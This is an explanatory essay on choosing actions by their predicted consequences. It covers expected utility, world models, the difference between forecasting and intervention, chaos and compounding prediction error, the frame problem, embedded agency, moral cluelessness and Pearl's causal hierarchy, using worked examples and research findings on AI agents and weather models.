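# Predicting the consequences of actions: world models and the charge that definitions of intelligence are circular

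## Choosing actions by their consequences

Decision theory, economics and much of artificial intelligence research describe choice in roughly the same way. An agent, such as a person, an animal, a company or a machine, has several possible actions, each leading to some result, and it should pick the one whose result it values most. To do this, it must know what it wants and have some way to predict what each action would lead to. Wants are often easy to state (a patient wants to recover, an investor wants a return), but working out which action would achieve them can be very hard.

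This raises the question of whether choosing well requires knowing the laws of the system acted on. These laws are the regularities that determine how the system changes, and they still hold when someone acts on it. If good choices depend on good predictions, a second question is whether it is circular to define intelligence as getting good results or as predicting well. The charge is that choosing or predicting well already takes intelligence.

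### A courier and an icy bridge

Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel across a river and can either drive over an icy bridge, which is quicker, or take a longer road around. The *state* is the condition of everything relevant at the moment of choice, including where the van is, how heavy its load is, and how icy the bridge is. The *actions* are taking the bridge and taking the road. An *outcome* is the state or course of events that follows an action, such as a prompt delivery or a van in the river. *Utility* is a number for how much the courier values an outcome. Taking the bridge has a utility of 10 if it holds and −50 if it gives way, while taking the road, which is slow but certain, has a utility of 6.

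These numbers do not yet tell the courier what to do. What is missing is the *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. With it the courier can work out the *expected utility* of each action, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′), summed over all possible next states s′.

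If the bridge holds with probability 0.99, it scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−50) = 9.4, which is more than the road's 6. If it holds with probability 0.90, it scores 9 − 5 = 4, and the road is the better choice. In general the bridge scores 60p − 50, where p is the probability that it holds, so the choice reverses at p = 56/60, or about 0.933. The courier's preferences are the same on either side of that threshold. Preferences alone never determine which action to choose, because even judging that one action is better whatever happens requires knowing what could happen.

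The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists several interpretations of p that the formula permits: the agent's own degree of belief, an objective chance, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. These can recommend different actions when the agent's beliefs are wrong. A courier who believes the probability is 0.99 when the true chance is 0.90 will take the bridge and do worse, by an average of 2 units per trip, than one who takes the road. The choice is still correct given the courier's beliefs. An agent can therefore be judged by whether it chooses sensibly given its predictions or by whether its way of choosing tends to turn out well, and only the second standard depends on how accurate the predictions are.

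To choose an action by its expected utility, a chooser needs to know how likely each outcome is and how much better one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank the same, but the expected utilities become 4 and 4.4, so the walker should leave the umbrella at home.

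The courier must also decide how far ahead to look. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which the outcomes of an action count. Suppose the bridge holds with probability 0.95. For a single crossing, the bridge scores 7, which is better than the road's 6. But suppose the courier has to return by the same route, and the scores of 10, −50 and 6 apply to the whole round trip. If the two crossings are independent, the bridge holds both times with probability 0.9025 and scores only about 4.2. The longer horizon makes the road the better choice, even though the ice and the courier's preferences are the same.

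Expected utility is the prevailing rule for choices of this kind, but it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on those rivals (2022) lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the challenges to expected utility. Someone who switches to another rule still needs information about consequences. For example, a very cautious courier might compare actions only by their worst possible outcome, and so take the road however small the chance that the bridge collapses. That courier no longer needs p, but still needs to know that the bridge can collapse and the road cannot.

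### Small-scale models

An agent rarely has the true transition function, but it may have a *world model*. A world model is anything inside the agent, or available to it, that approximates the transition function well enough to predict an action's consequences. The courier's world model might be long experience of the bridge, an engineer's table of safe loads, or a computer simulation.

The idea, though not the exact phrase, is usually traced to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) also used bridges as an example. Craik observed that people can design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building it haphazardly and waiting to see whether it falls down. The designer translates the external situation into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the real bridge. A machine can do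 the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as the tide does. Craik proposed that brains also work this way. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out the alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

Craik did not require the model to be a perfect copy. It has to work in the same way as the original "in the aspects under consideration", and he expected any such analogy to break down somewhere. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give this tolerance a mathematical form. They count as a world model any estimate of the transition probabilities whose error stays within a bound ε:

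|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

where P̂ is the estimate and P the truth. How small ε has to be depends on the decision. If the bridge really holds with probability 0.99, the courier's estimate can be too low by 0.05 and the bridge still comes out ahead. If the true figure is 0.94, an estimate of 0.93 is enough to change the choice.

In artificial intelligence, the first world models were handwritten. *Business World Model* (2026) gives the example of Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 work, which described each action by its preconditions and effects so that a program could search for a sequence of actions that reached its goal. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton used "world model" to mean a model that a machine learns as it goes along and uses to plan, comparing possible actions by running the model forward before acting. People have since applied the term to video generators, robot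 controllers and the internal states of language models. Fortune (2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calling it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today".

In *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term in a rival sense that leaves out actions. They require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, as when a robot vacuum cleaner tracks its position on a floor plan. They leave the effects of actions for later work. They also deny that perfect prediction is enough. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

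The table would count as a model under Richens and colleagues' definition if it covered every state and action. So the two camps disagree about whether "model" describes what a system can predict or how it is organised inside. A complete table works as well as anything else for choosing an action. The internal organisation matters when a case comes up that the table does not contain, which happens nearly always in anything much bigger than tic-tac-toe.

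### What will happen, and what would happen if

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen as things stand. To choose an action, an agent needs to estimate what would happen if it took each possible action, including the ones it ends up rejecting. It is easy to confuse these two kinds of estimate, even when the forecast is accurate.

Suppose the courier consults a log of past crossings and finds that the bridge held 99 times out of 100. If drivers with heavy loads have always gone round by the road, the log predicts very well how crossings turn out, because only light vans cross. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if the courier drove a heavy van onto the ice, where the probability that the bridge holds might be 0.90. An *intervention* sets a variable by acting on it, as opposed to observing the value it happens to take, and the transition function has to describe interventions.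 Adding each van's weight to the log would only reveal that it contains no heavy crossings. The courier would need other evidence, such as a trial with a heavy load or an engineer's calculation of what the ice and the bridge can bear. Often nobody knows which influence on the earlier choices, such as weight, is missing from the log.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more serious, hypothetical case from medicine. A hospital wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook. The forecast is accurate because patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy,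 so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited and keeps giving it to those who benefit little. Survival in the two groups moves further apart, and the model separates them even better than before. Anyone who checked only the model's predictive accuracy would judge the policy a success.

The example is hypothetical but rests on realistic medical assumptions, and the paper's numerical experiments produced the same pattern without extreme treatment effects. The paper also proves that, in the setting it studies, if a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start acting on it, the model was useless for the decision, because acting on it changed nobody's outcome.

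The opposite mistake is to treat the outcome as fixed whatever one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. On the causal view the entry describes, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good".

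Not all philosophers accept this. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the agent not to take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but cannot cause it to be there. Causal decision theorists take both boxes and evidential decision theorists take only the closed one. Both can express their answer as an expected utility because they interpret "the probability of the outcome given the act" differently. The dispute hardly matters for a courier or a doctor, since both interpretations give the same answer when the act carries no information about background conditions beyond what the agent already knows. The radiotherapy case goes wrong under either interpretation because the hospital never estimated survival separately for treatment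 and no treatment. Researchers who build world models have reached the same requirement through engineering. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a useful model must predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together.

### Having a model and having a policy that works

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, whether or not anyone used prediction to arrive at it. "Never take a heavy van over the bridge in winter" is a policy. The courier can follow it without estimating anything, and if the rule is good, the parcels will arrive. Someone may have worked it out from the strength of the ice, or the firm may have kept the habits of drivers who never fell through the ice.

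An agent can also have an excellent world model and still choose badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let AI agents try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before committing to them in the real one. They tested four kinds of task, including grid puzzles and robot manipulation. Most of the agents did slightly worse on average with this option than without it, the exceptions being the GPT-5 family. Some hardly ever ran a simulation, and others ran one and then misread the result or failed to act on it. Since the simulator was accurate, these failures must lie in how the agents used it. The AI models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

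In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) measured how much correct predictions help a language model choose actions when everything else stays the same. They took 1,590 decision points from a text-based household game, each with four candidate actions, and used a planning program to find the best action at each. Three language models then scored the candidates, sometimes with a note describing what each action would lead to.

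| Note attached to each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True observations clearly helped, but the models' own predictions did not. Even when Llama-8B (bottom row) saw exactly what each action would produce, it still picked a wrong one about a fifth of the time. A model can know the next state without knowing how far that state is from the goal.

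Over whole games, writing out its own predictions raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true observations did (88.8%). Yet two thirds of the objects it imagined finding were not there. Notes that only recalled what the agent had seen earlier produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions helped mainly by restating, at the moment of choice, what the model already believed about each option. If they are right, doing better after "imagining" outcomes does not show that an agent can predict them.

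Inferring from bad choices that a system lacks a model is just as risky. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied neural networks trained to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. When they reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the world model was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the network trained on random walks and found a faithful map. From its internal activity they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also recover which intersection a legal move would lead to in 89.2% of the cases they tested, which means the network had effectively learned a transition function.

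The network nevertheless made at least one illegal move on 8.5% of its test rides, and on 25.6% when the researchers kept forcing it into detours. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of these errors to a weakening of the network's internal signal for the current intersection. This happened on long rides that were still far from their destination, where signals for other intersections also interfered with the correct one. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of detour rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. A smaller network, whose map was no more accurate overall, reached 77.5%.

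## Why consequences are hard to predict

The taxi network had a nearly faithful map of Manhattan, but it still made illegal moves on long rides. Predictions that are accurate for one step often become inaccurate over many, as errors accumulate. Accumulated error is one of several obstacles to prediction. Faster computers help with some and better measurement helps with others, but a few would still hinder an agent with plenty of both.

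### Too many futures

Suppose the courier plans a whole day and can choose among 10 actions at each of 20 points, which makes 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a million times faster would finish in just over a day, but adding six more actions to the plan would bring the time back to about 3,000 years. If chance also gives every action two possible outcomes, each sequence of 20 actions can unfold in about a million ways.

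A planner can avoid examining every sequence of actions when many sequences lead to the same state. If what happens next depends only on the present state, the planner can work backwards from the last step, recording how good each state is and ignoring how the planner reached it. With 1,000 possible states and 10 actions at each of 20 steps, that takes 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 evaluations instead of 10²⁰. This method, called dynamic programming, works well only when there are few states. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world give more than a billion states, and sixty give more than a billion billion. In most real problems a planner has to leave nearly all possible futures unexamined, so it needs some way to guess which ones are worth examining.

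### Small errors at the start

Predicting even one future can be hard. Around 1960 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation from numbers on an earlier printout and got quite different weather. The printout had rounded the numbers, and *Chaos at fifty*, in Physics Today, recounts that the rounding errors grew steadily until they dominated the result. Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) showed that small errors normally grow this way in a broad class of equations whose solutions stay within bounds but never repeat. The equations contain no randomness, but a forecaster who knew them perfectly could still go wrong because of a small error in the starting numbers.

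If an initial error δ doubles at every step, it grows to δ × 2ⁿ after n steps and reaches size 1 when n = log₂(1/δ). An error of one millionth takes about 20 steps to reach that size. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to one part in a billion, adds only about 10 steps, as does each further thousandfold improvement. A forecaster can therefore always see further, but the precision required grows exponentially with the number of steps.

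There may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however precisely it is measured. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "butterfly effect" for systems with many interacting scales, in which smaller errors grow faster. An error in a gust of wind soon spreads to the storm around it, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. If halving the error added two days, the next halving one day, the next half a day and so on, all the improvements together could never add more than four days.

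Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, on dates in 2020 and adjusted each starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and in the longest runs some skill lasted 33 days. But finding these starting states required knowing the later weather, and nobody has yet found a way to find them in real time. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%. Much of the adjustment therefore probably made up for GraphCast's own flaws, so the experiment is weak evidence about how far ahead real forecasts could be accurate.

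AI weather models also seem to owe some of their accuracy to leaving out small, fast motions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that these models rival physics-based ones but lack the butterfly effect, because tiny errors grow slowly in them. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) discusses work suggesting that even GenCast, which produces a range of forecasts, understates error growth at the smallest and largest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the slow error growth to training data that omit small, fast motions. The models learn how those motions usually affect the large-scale weather without following them. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time, and so captures faster changes, stays skilful for 2.0 days. The hourly version also builds on its own output 24 times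 as often, which may explain part of the gap. But the team also varied how much small-scale detail models saw in a simpler simulated system, and those trained on complete data were about seven times worse at forecasting the large scales.

An agent can therefore benefit from predicting less, because it rarely needs to know the exact course of events to make a choice. The courier needs to know how likely the ice is to hold, but doesn't need to predict the path of every crack.

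### Small errors in the model

Lorenz's forecaster has the right equations but a slightly wrong starting point. An agent with a learned world model usually has slightly wrong equations too. If its model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require about 99.9% accuracy at each step. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that one mistake spoils everything after it.

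Many predictions are off by some amount instead of simply right or wrong, and then a great deal depends on the system. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. After H steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1), or Hε when L = 1.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on learning by trial and error, gives the same growth rate in a simplified form. With ε = 0.01, the bound works out as follows:

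| Stretch per step (L) | Error after 10 steps, at most | Error after 100 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1,378 |

A room with a thermostat is an example of the top row, because the temperature drifts back towards the setting wherever it starts, and old errors fade. In a chaotic system L is above 1, and errors in the model grow in the same way as errors in the starting point.

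Prediction errors build up when a model feeds its predictions back in as if they were observations. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested this by planting a false fact in the state that a text-based world model was tracking. The false fact kept affecting the results when the model built each prediction on the one before, but the effect faded when the model reasoned its way to the later state without re-entering its own predictions. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) gave three learned models of a robot's surroundings the same 100 actions. Their predicted images were about equally good early on, but by step 100 one model's images were severely corrupted, and the model trained specifically for long runs had the best ones. Longer simulated runs still improved the robot's learning over the range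 tested, so a planner can tolerate some error.

Prediction error does not have to grow exponentially. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a network whose average prediction can move only a limited distance per step. This limits how far predictions can stray, but they can still be wrong. Planners also keep their simulated runs short or correct them with fresh observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that several such remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

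### Side effects and the frame problem

So far the agent has known which features of the world to track. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that this was surprisingly hard to achieve in formal logic, a difficulty they called the *frame problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program cannot conclude that the object is still blue without a third rule, that moving an object does not change its colour. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a programmer would have to write nearly 100,000 such rules about what actions do not change.

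The obvious fix is to assume that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. A conclusion based on this default must be withdrawn when an exception is found. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers developed logics that do, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

An agent has to work out the relevant consequences of its actions without spending too long on the irrelevant ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. The second robot, R1D1, is designed to deduce the side effects of its plans. The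 bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, but it is still outside the room dismissing thousands of irrelevant implications when the bomb goes off.

R1D1 fails because an action has endless consequences and almost none of them matter. R2D1 also fails, because it has to derive and inspect each consequence before it can label it irrelevant, so it does all of R1D1's work plus the labelling. The designers need a robot that thinks of the bomb without having to think of most other consequences. Dennett stresses that more knowledge would not solve the problem. R1D1 could know the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon and a 0.999996 chance that there will be no live elephants in the room, and it would still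 have to find the effect that mattered in time to use it.

Relevance also depends on what the agent is doing. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A programmer could write rules for recognising each context, but the robot would need to know which features to use in recognising it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress of contexts. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, because none is a fridgeon any more. The assumption therefore holds only for a sensible choice of things to describe.

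McCarthy pointed out a related difficulty, which is that no list of the conditions an action needs in order to work is ever complete. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a leak in the boat or a bridge upstream. The courier's plan likewise assumes that the van will start, that the police have not closed the road and that the parcel is in the back.

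Practical systems cope by accepting mistakes. Many programs update only the facts an action directly concerns, so a program that moves a cup may fail to record that the spoon in it has moved too. Others rely on descriptions of typical situations, which fail when something unusual happens. People also overlook consequences they could have worked out, as beginners at chess often do. Fodor replied that human fallibility shows that people stop thinking at some point, but doesn't explain how they stop at roughly the right one. Much of the difficulty comes from picturing thought as inference over stored sentences. A neural network does not work out one by one which facts an action leaves unchanged, but philosophers disagree about whether this removes the wider problem or turns it into the question of whether the network responds to the right things.

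### The chooser is part of the world

All the examples so far have treated the agent as if it stood outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares someone playing a video game with someone living an ordinary life. The player could in principle hold the entire game in mind, and never has to think about their own brain. A person living an ordinary life is part of the world, and so is smaller than it. No agent in that position has room for a complete model of the world, because the model would have to include the agent, and the model itself, in full detail.

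A standard way of handling ignorance is to list every way the world might be, give each a probability and rule out possibilities as evidence arrives, but this is less reliable if the true world is too big to be on the list. The agent's predictions can still do nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may get causes wrong. Good predictions are then of limited help in choosing an action, because that choice depends on what causes what.

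Predictions can also change the outcomes they describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a cartographer mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else to prove it wrong, so any map the cartographer publishes will be false. In the radiotherapy example, by contrast, acting on the forecast made it look better.

An agent that can predict its own actions may be unable to evaluate the ones it won't take. Suppose an agent wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it also understands itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it might calculate the probability of each result given that it takes the $5. That means dividing by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero, so the answer is undefined.

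An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse and take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and the rules of the situation. It searches for a proof about what each choice would pay. If it can prove that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement, P:

*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5; and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.*

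The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own logic is strong enough to prove this.
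5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. The proof therefore exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent believes that taking the $10 would pay nothing. Its proof of this is sound, so thinking longer does not help, but the belief is true in the logical sense only because the agent acts on it.

Making an agent slightly unsure of what it will do does not reliably help either. Suppose an agent is sure that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, because it would turn right only when broken. The agent can learn what the alternatives lead to by occasionally acting at random, but this can also mislead it. For example, someone applying to be a security guard might get away with one random theft because the interviewer could not have predicted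 it, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character might detect a settled willingness to steal and reject them.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of the question "what would happen if I did otherwise" for an agent that can predict itself. People take the $10 without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that future machines will fail to take it. Ordinary planning programs avoid needing such an account by treating their own action as an input that could take any value, which amounts to an intervention on themselves. This works well, but it assumes that someone has already drawn a line between the agent and the rest of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant regard as most of the work.

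### Effects that never end

The courier's horizon was a single trip, or at most a day, but some moral theories set no horizon. Consequentialism, in the version that the philosopher James Lenman attacked in 2000, holds that the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, however distant. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his argument. Many actions affect which people will later exist, and those people's lives have further effects with no foreseeable end, so anyone can foresee only a tiny fraction of an action's consequences. If consequentialism were true, people could hardly ever tell whether an action was right, and it would be almost impossible to establish even that Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust. Since he plainly was wrong, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

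In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes someone who stops to help an old woman across a road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child's life affects who is born later, so the effects of helping the woman do not die away.

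The later effects of an action also do not cancel out. Suppose helping the woman has 10,000 later effects, each as likely to be good as bad, and each as large as the benefit to her. Their total behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. Its average size, whether good or bad, is about 80 times the original benefit, so nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than walking past.

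Greaves replies that the effects can still cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator being born in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If the two stories in each pair get equal probability, the unknown effects add zero to the difference in expected value, and the benefit to the woman determines which action is better. An agent needs to know only how the two actions differ in expected value, so it can compare them without predicting their distant effects.

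Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. That principle can give contradictory results. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives a probability of one half that the book is red, while dividing them into ten colours gives one tenth. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle fails, but argues that some narrower version must be right, since medical statistics and ordinary reasoning about coins depend on one. She thinks it clearly applies to paired stories that differ only in which action comes first.

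Other cases have no such symmetry. Distributing bednets against malaria saves children's lives, and charity evaluators count that benefit. It also affects the size of the population for decades, and perhaps much longer. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is harmful and that it is beneficial, and they do not simply cancel out. Greaves calls it *complex cluelessness* when there are reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one action, reasons to expect them to favour the other, and no clear way to weigh them.

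One response represents the donor's uncertainty with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose the direct benefit is worth 10, and the knock-on effects are worth −30 on one reasonable estimate and +30 on another. Giving is then worth −20 or +40, compared with 0 for not giving. A permissive rule, which rejects an action only if some alternative beats it on every estimate, allows both giving and not giving. A strict rule allows neither, because it rejects an action if some alternative beats it on any estimate. Greaves leaves open the simpler view that the donor should settle on a single probability estimate and choose by expected value.

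Philosophers dispute how much of the problem remains. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that people can have good reason to follow them. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases does not hold, which would put even the case of the old woman back in doubt. Chappell, in a reply also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, separates what matters from what people can find out, since consequences nobody can foresee may still be important. That is a fair defence of consequentialism as an account of value, but it does not help the donor decide what to do. An agent with a short horizon avoids the difficulty but ignores effects that may matter a great deal.

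### Knowledge, computation and principle

These obstacles require different solutions. With unlimited computing power, a planner with an accurate world model could examine all 10²⁰ sequences, and R1D1, which had the facts it needed but ran out of time, could have finished its reasoning. Both problems come from limited computation, and the practical solution is to find a good way to decide what not to examine.

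Poor measurements and slightly wrong models are limits of knowledge, and more computing power does little to overcome them. Some of these limits are easier to overcome than others. In a system where errors fade, a rough model may be enough, while in a chaotic one each extra step of prediction requires twice the precision. The forecaster may also lack the laws of the system, if prediction requires them. The bednet case is also limited by knowledge if better evidence about population would settle it, but if there is no correct way to weigh the arguments, more evidence may not be enough.

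The remaining limits are limits in principle. Where smaller errors grow fast enough, any error, however small, puts a fixed limit on how far ahead a detailed forecast can reach. An agent cannot contain a complete model of a world that contains the agent, and a published prediction cannot be accurate if the people whose actions it predicts are determined to defy it. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, also questions whether there is always a fact about what an action nobody took would have led to. If there is not, a chooser could know at most how probable each outcome of a rejected option would have been, which is all the expected-utility formula requires.

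## Whether prediction requires the laws of the system

Precise measurements and fast computers are of little use to an agent that doesn't know how its surroundings work. This suggests that anyone who chooses actions for their results must know the laws of whatever they are acting on. Step by step, the argument is:

1. To choose an action for its outcome, an agent must estimate what each available action would lead to.
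2. The agent has never tried some of these actions, so its records do not cover them.
3. To get from its records to an untried action, it needs regularities that still hold when someone acts on the system.
4. Such regularities are the laws of the system.
5. The agent therefore needs to know the laws of the system.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright came close to this argument in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). TIAA, an insurance company for college teachers, had written to tell her that its customers lived longer on average than those of ordinary insurers, but that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Cartwright distinguishes *laws of association*, which describe how often things occur together, from *causal laws*, which describe what makes things happen. Holding a TIAA policy is associated with a longer life, but buying one is a bad way to live longer, while giving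 up smoking is a good one. She argues that the difference must lie in the causal laws.

Her conclusion is about what makes a strategy effective, and people can use an effective strategy without knowing why it works. She mentions canal builders who discovered that spraying oil on swamps stops malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets does not. The oil worked whatever they believed about malaria. The five-step argument includes the stronger claim that the chooser must know the laws.

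### Estimates and records

An agent that chooses actions by their outcomes must estimate those outcomes, but a rough comparison is often enough. For example, a courier only needs to know whether the bridge's chance of holding is above or below 0.933. The argument does not apply to an agent that follows a good policy out of habit, because that agent estimates nothing.

Whether an action is untried depends on how much detail the agent includes when describing it. No two crossings of the bridge are identical. A courier who treats today's crossing as a repeat of yesterday's assumes that the van's colour doesn't matter and that the ice is still as thick. Even using a record therefore requires some knowledge of how the system works.

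A complete table of cases would be an exception, because an agent could look up the result of any action in any state without going beyond its records. But such tables are feasible only for very small systems, and someone must have filled them in by trying the actions. A table compiled by watching what other people chose to do can be as misleading as the courier's log of light vans, however big it is.

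### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observation (*seeing*) from intervention (*doing*). Seeing concerns P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y in cases where X is x. Doing concerns P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if an intervention sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines X.

The two can point in opposite directions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. One possible explanation is that the drug saves lives and doctors prescribe it without regard to anything else that affects survival.

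The example has a different explanation. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, which nobody can observe. Of these resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

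| Survival rate | If the drug saves lives | If it mostly goes to resistant patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who happened to take the drug | 74% | 74% |
| Patients who happened not to take it | 32% | 32% |
| All patients, if doctors gave it to everyone | 74% | 25% |
| All patients, if doctors gave it to nobody | 32% | 40% |

In the right-hand column, only the resistant 25% survive if everyone gets the drug, while 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% survive if nobody does. The drug looked good because about three quarters of the people who took it were resistant. The two explanations call for opposite policies, but a hospital that recorded only who took the drug and who survived could not tell them apart, even with a billion patients.

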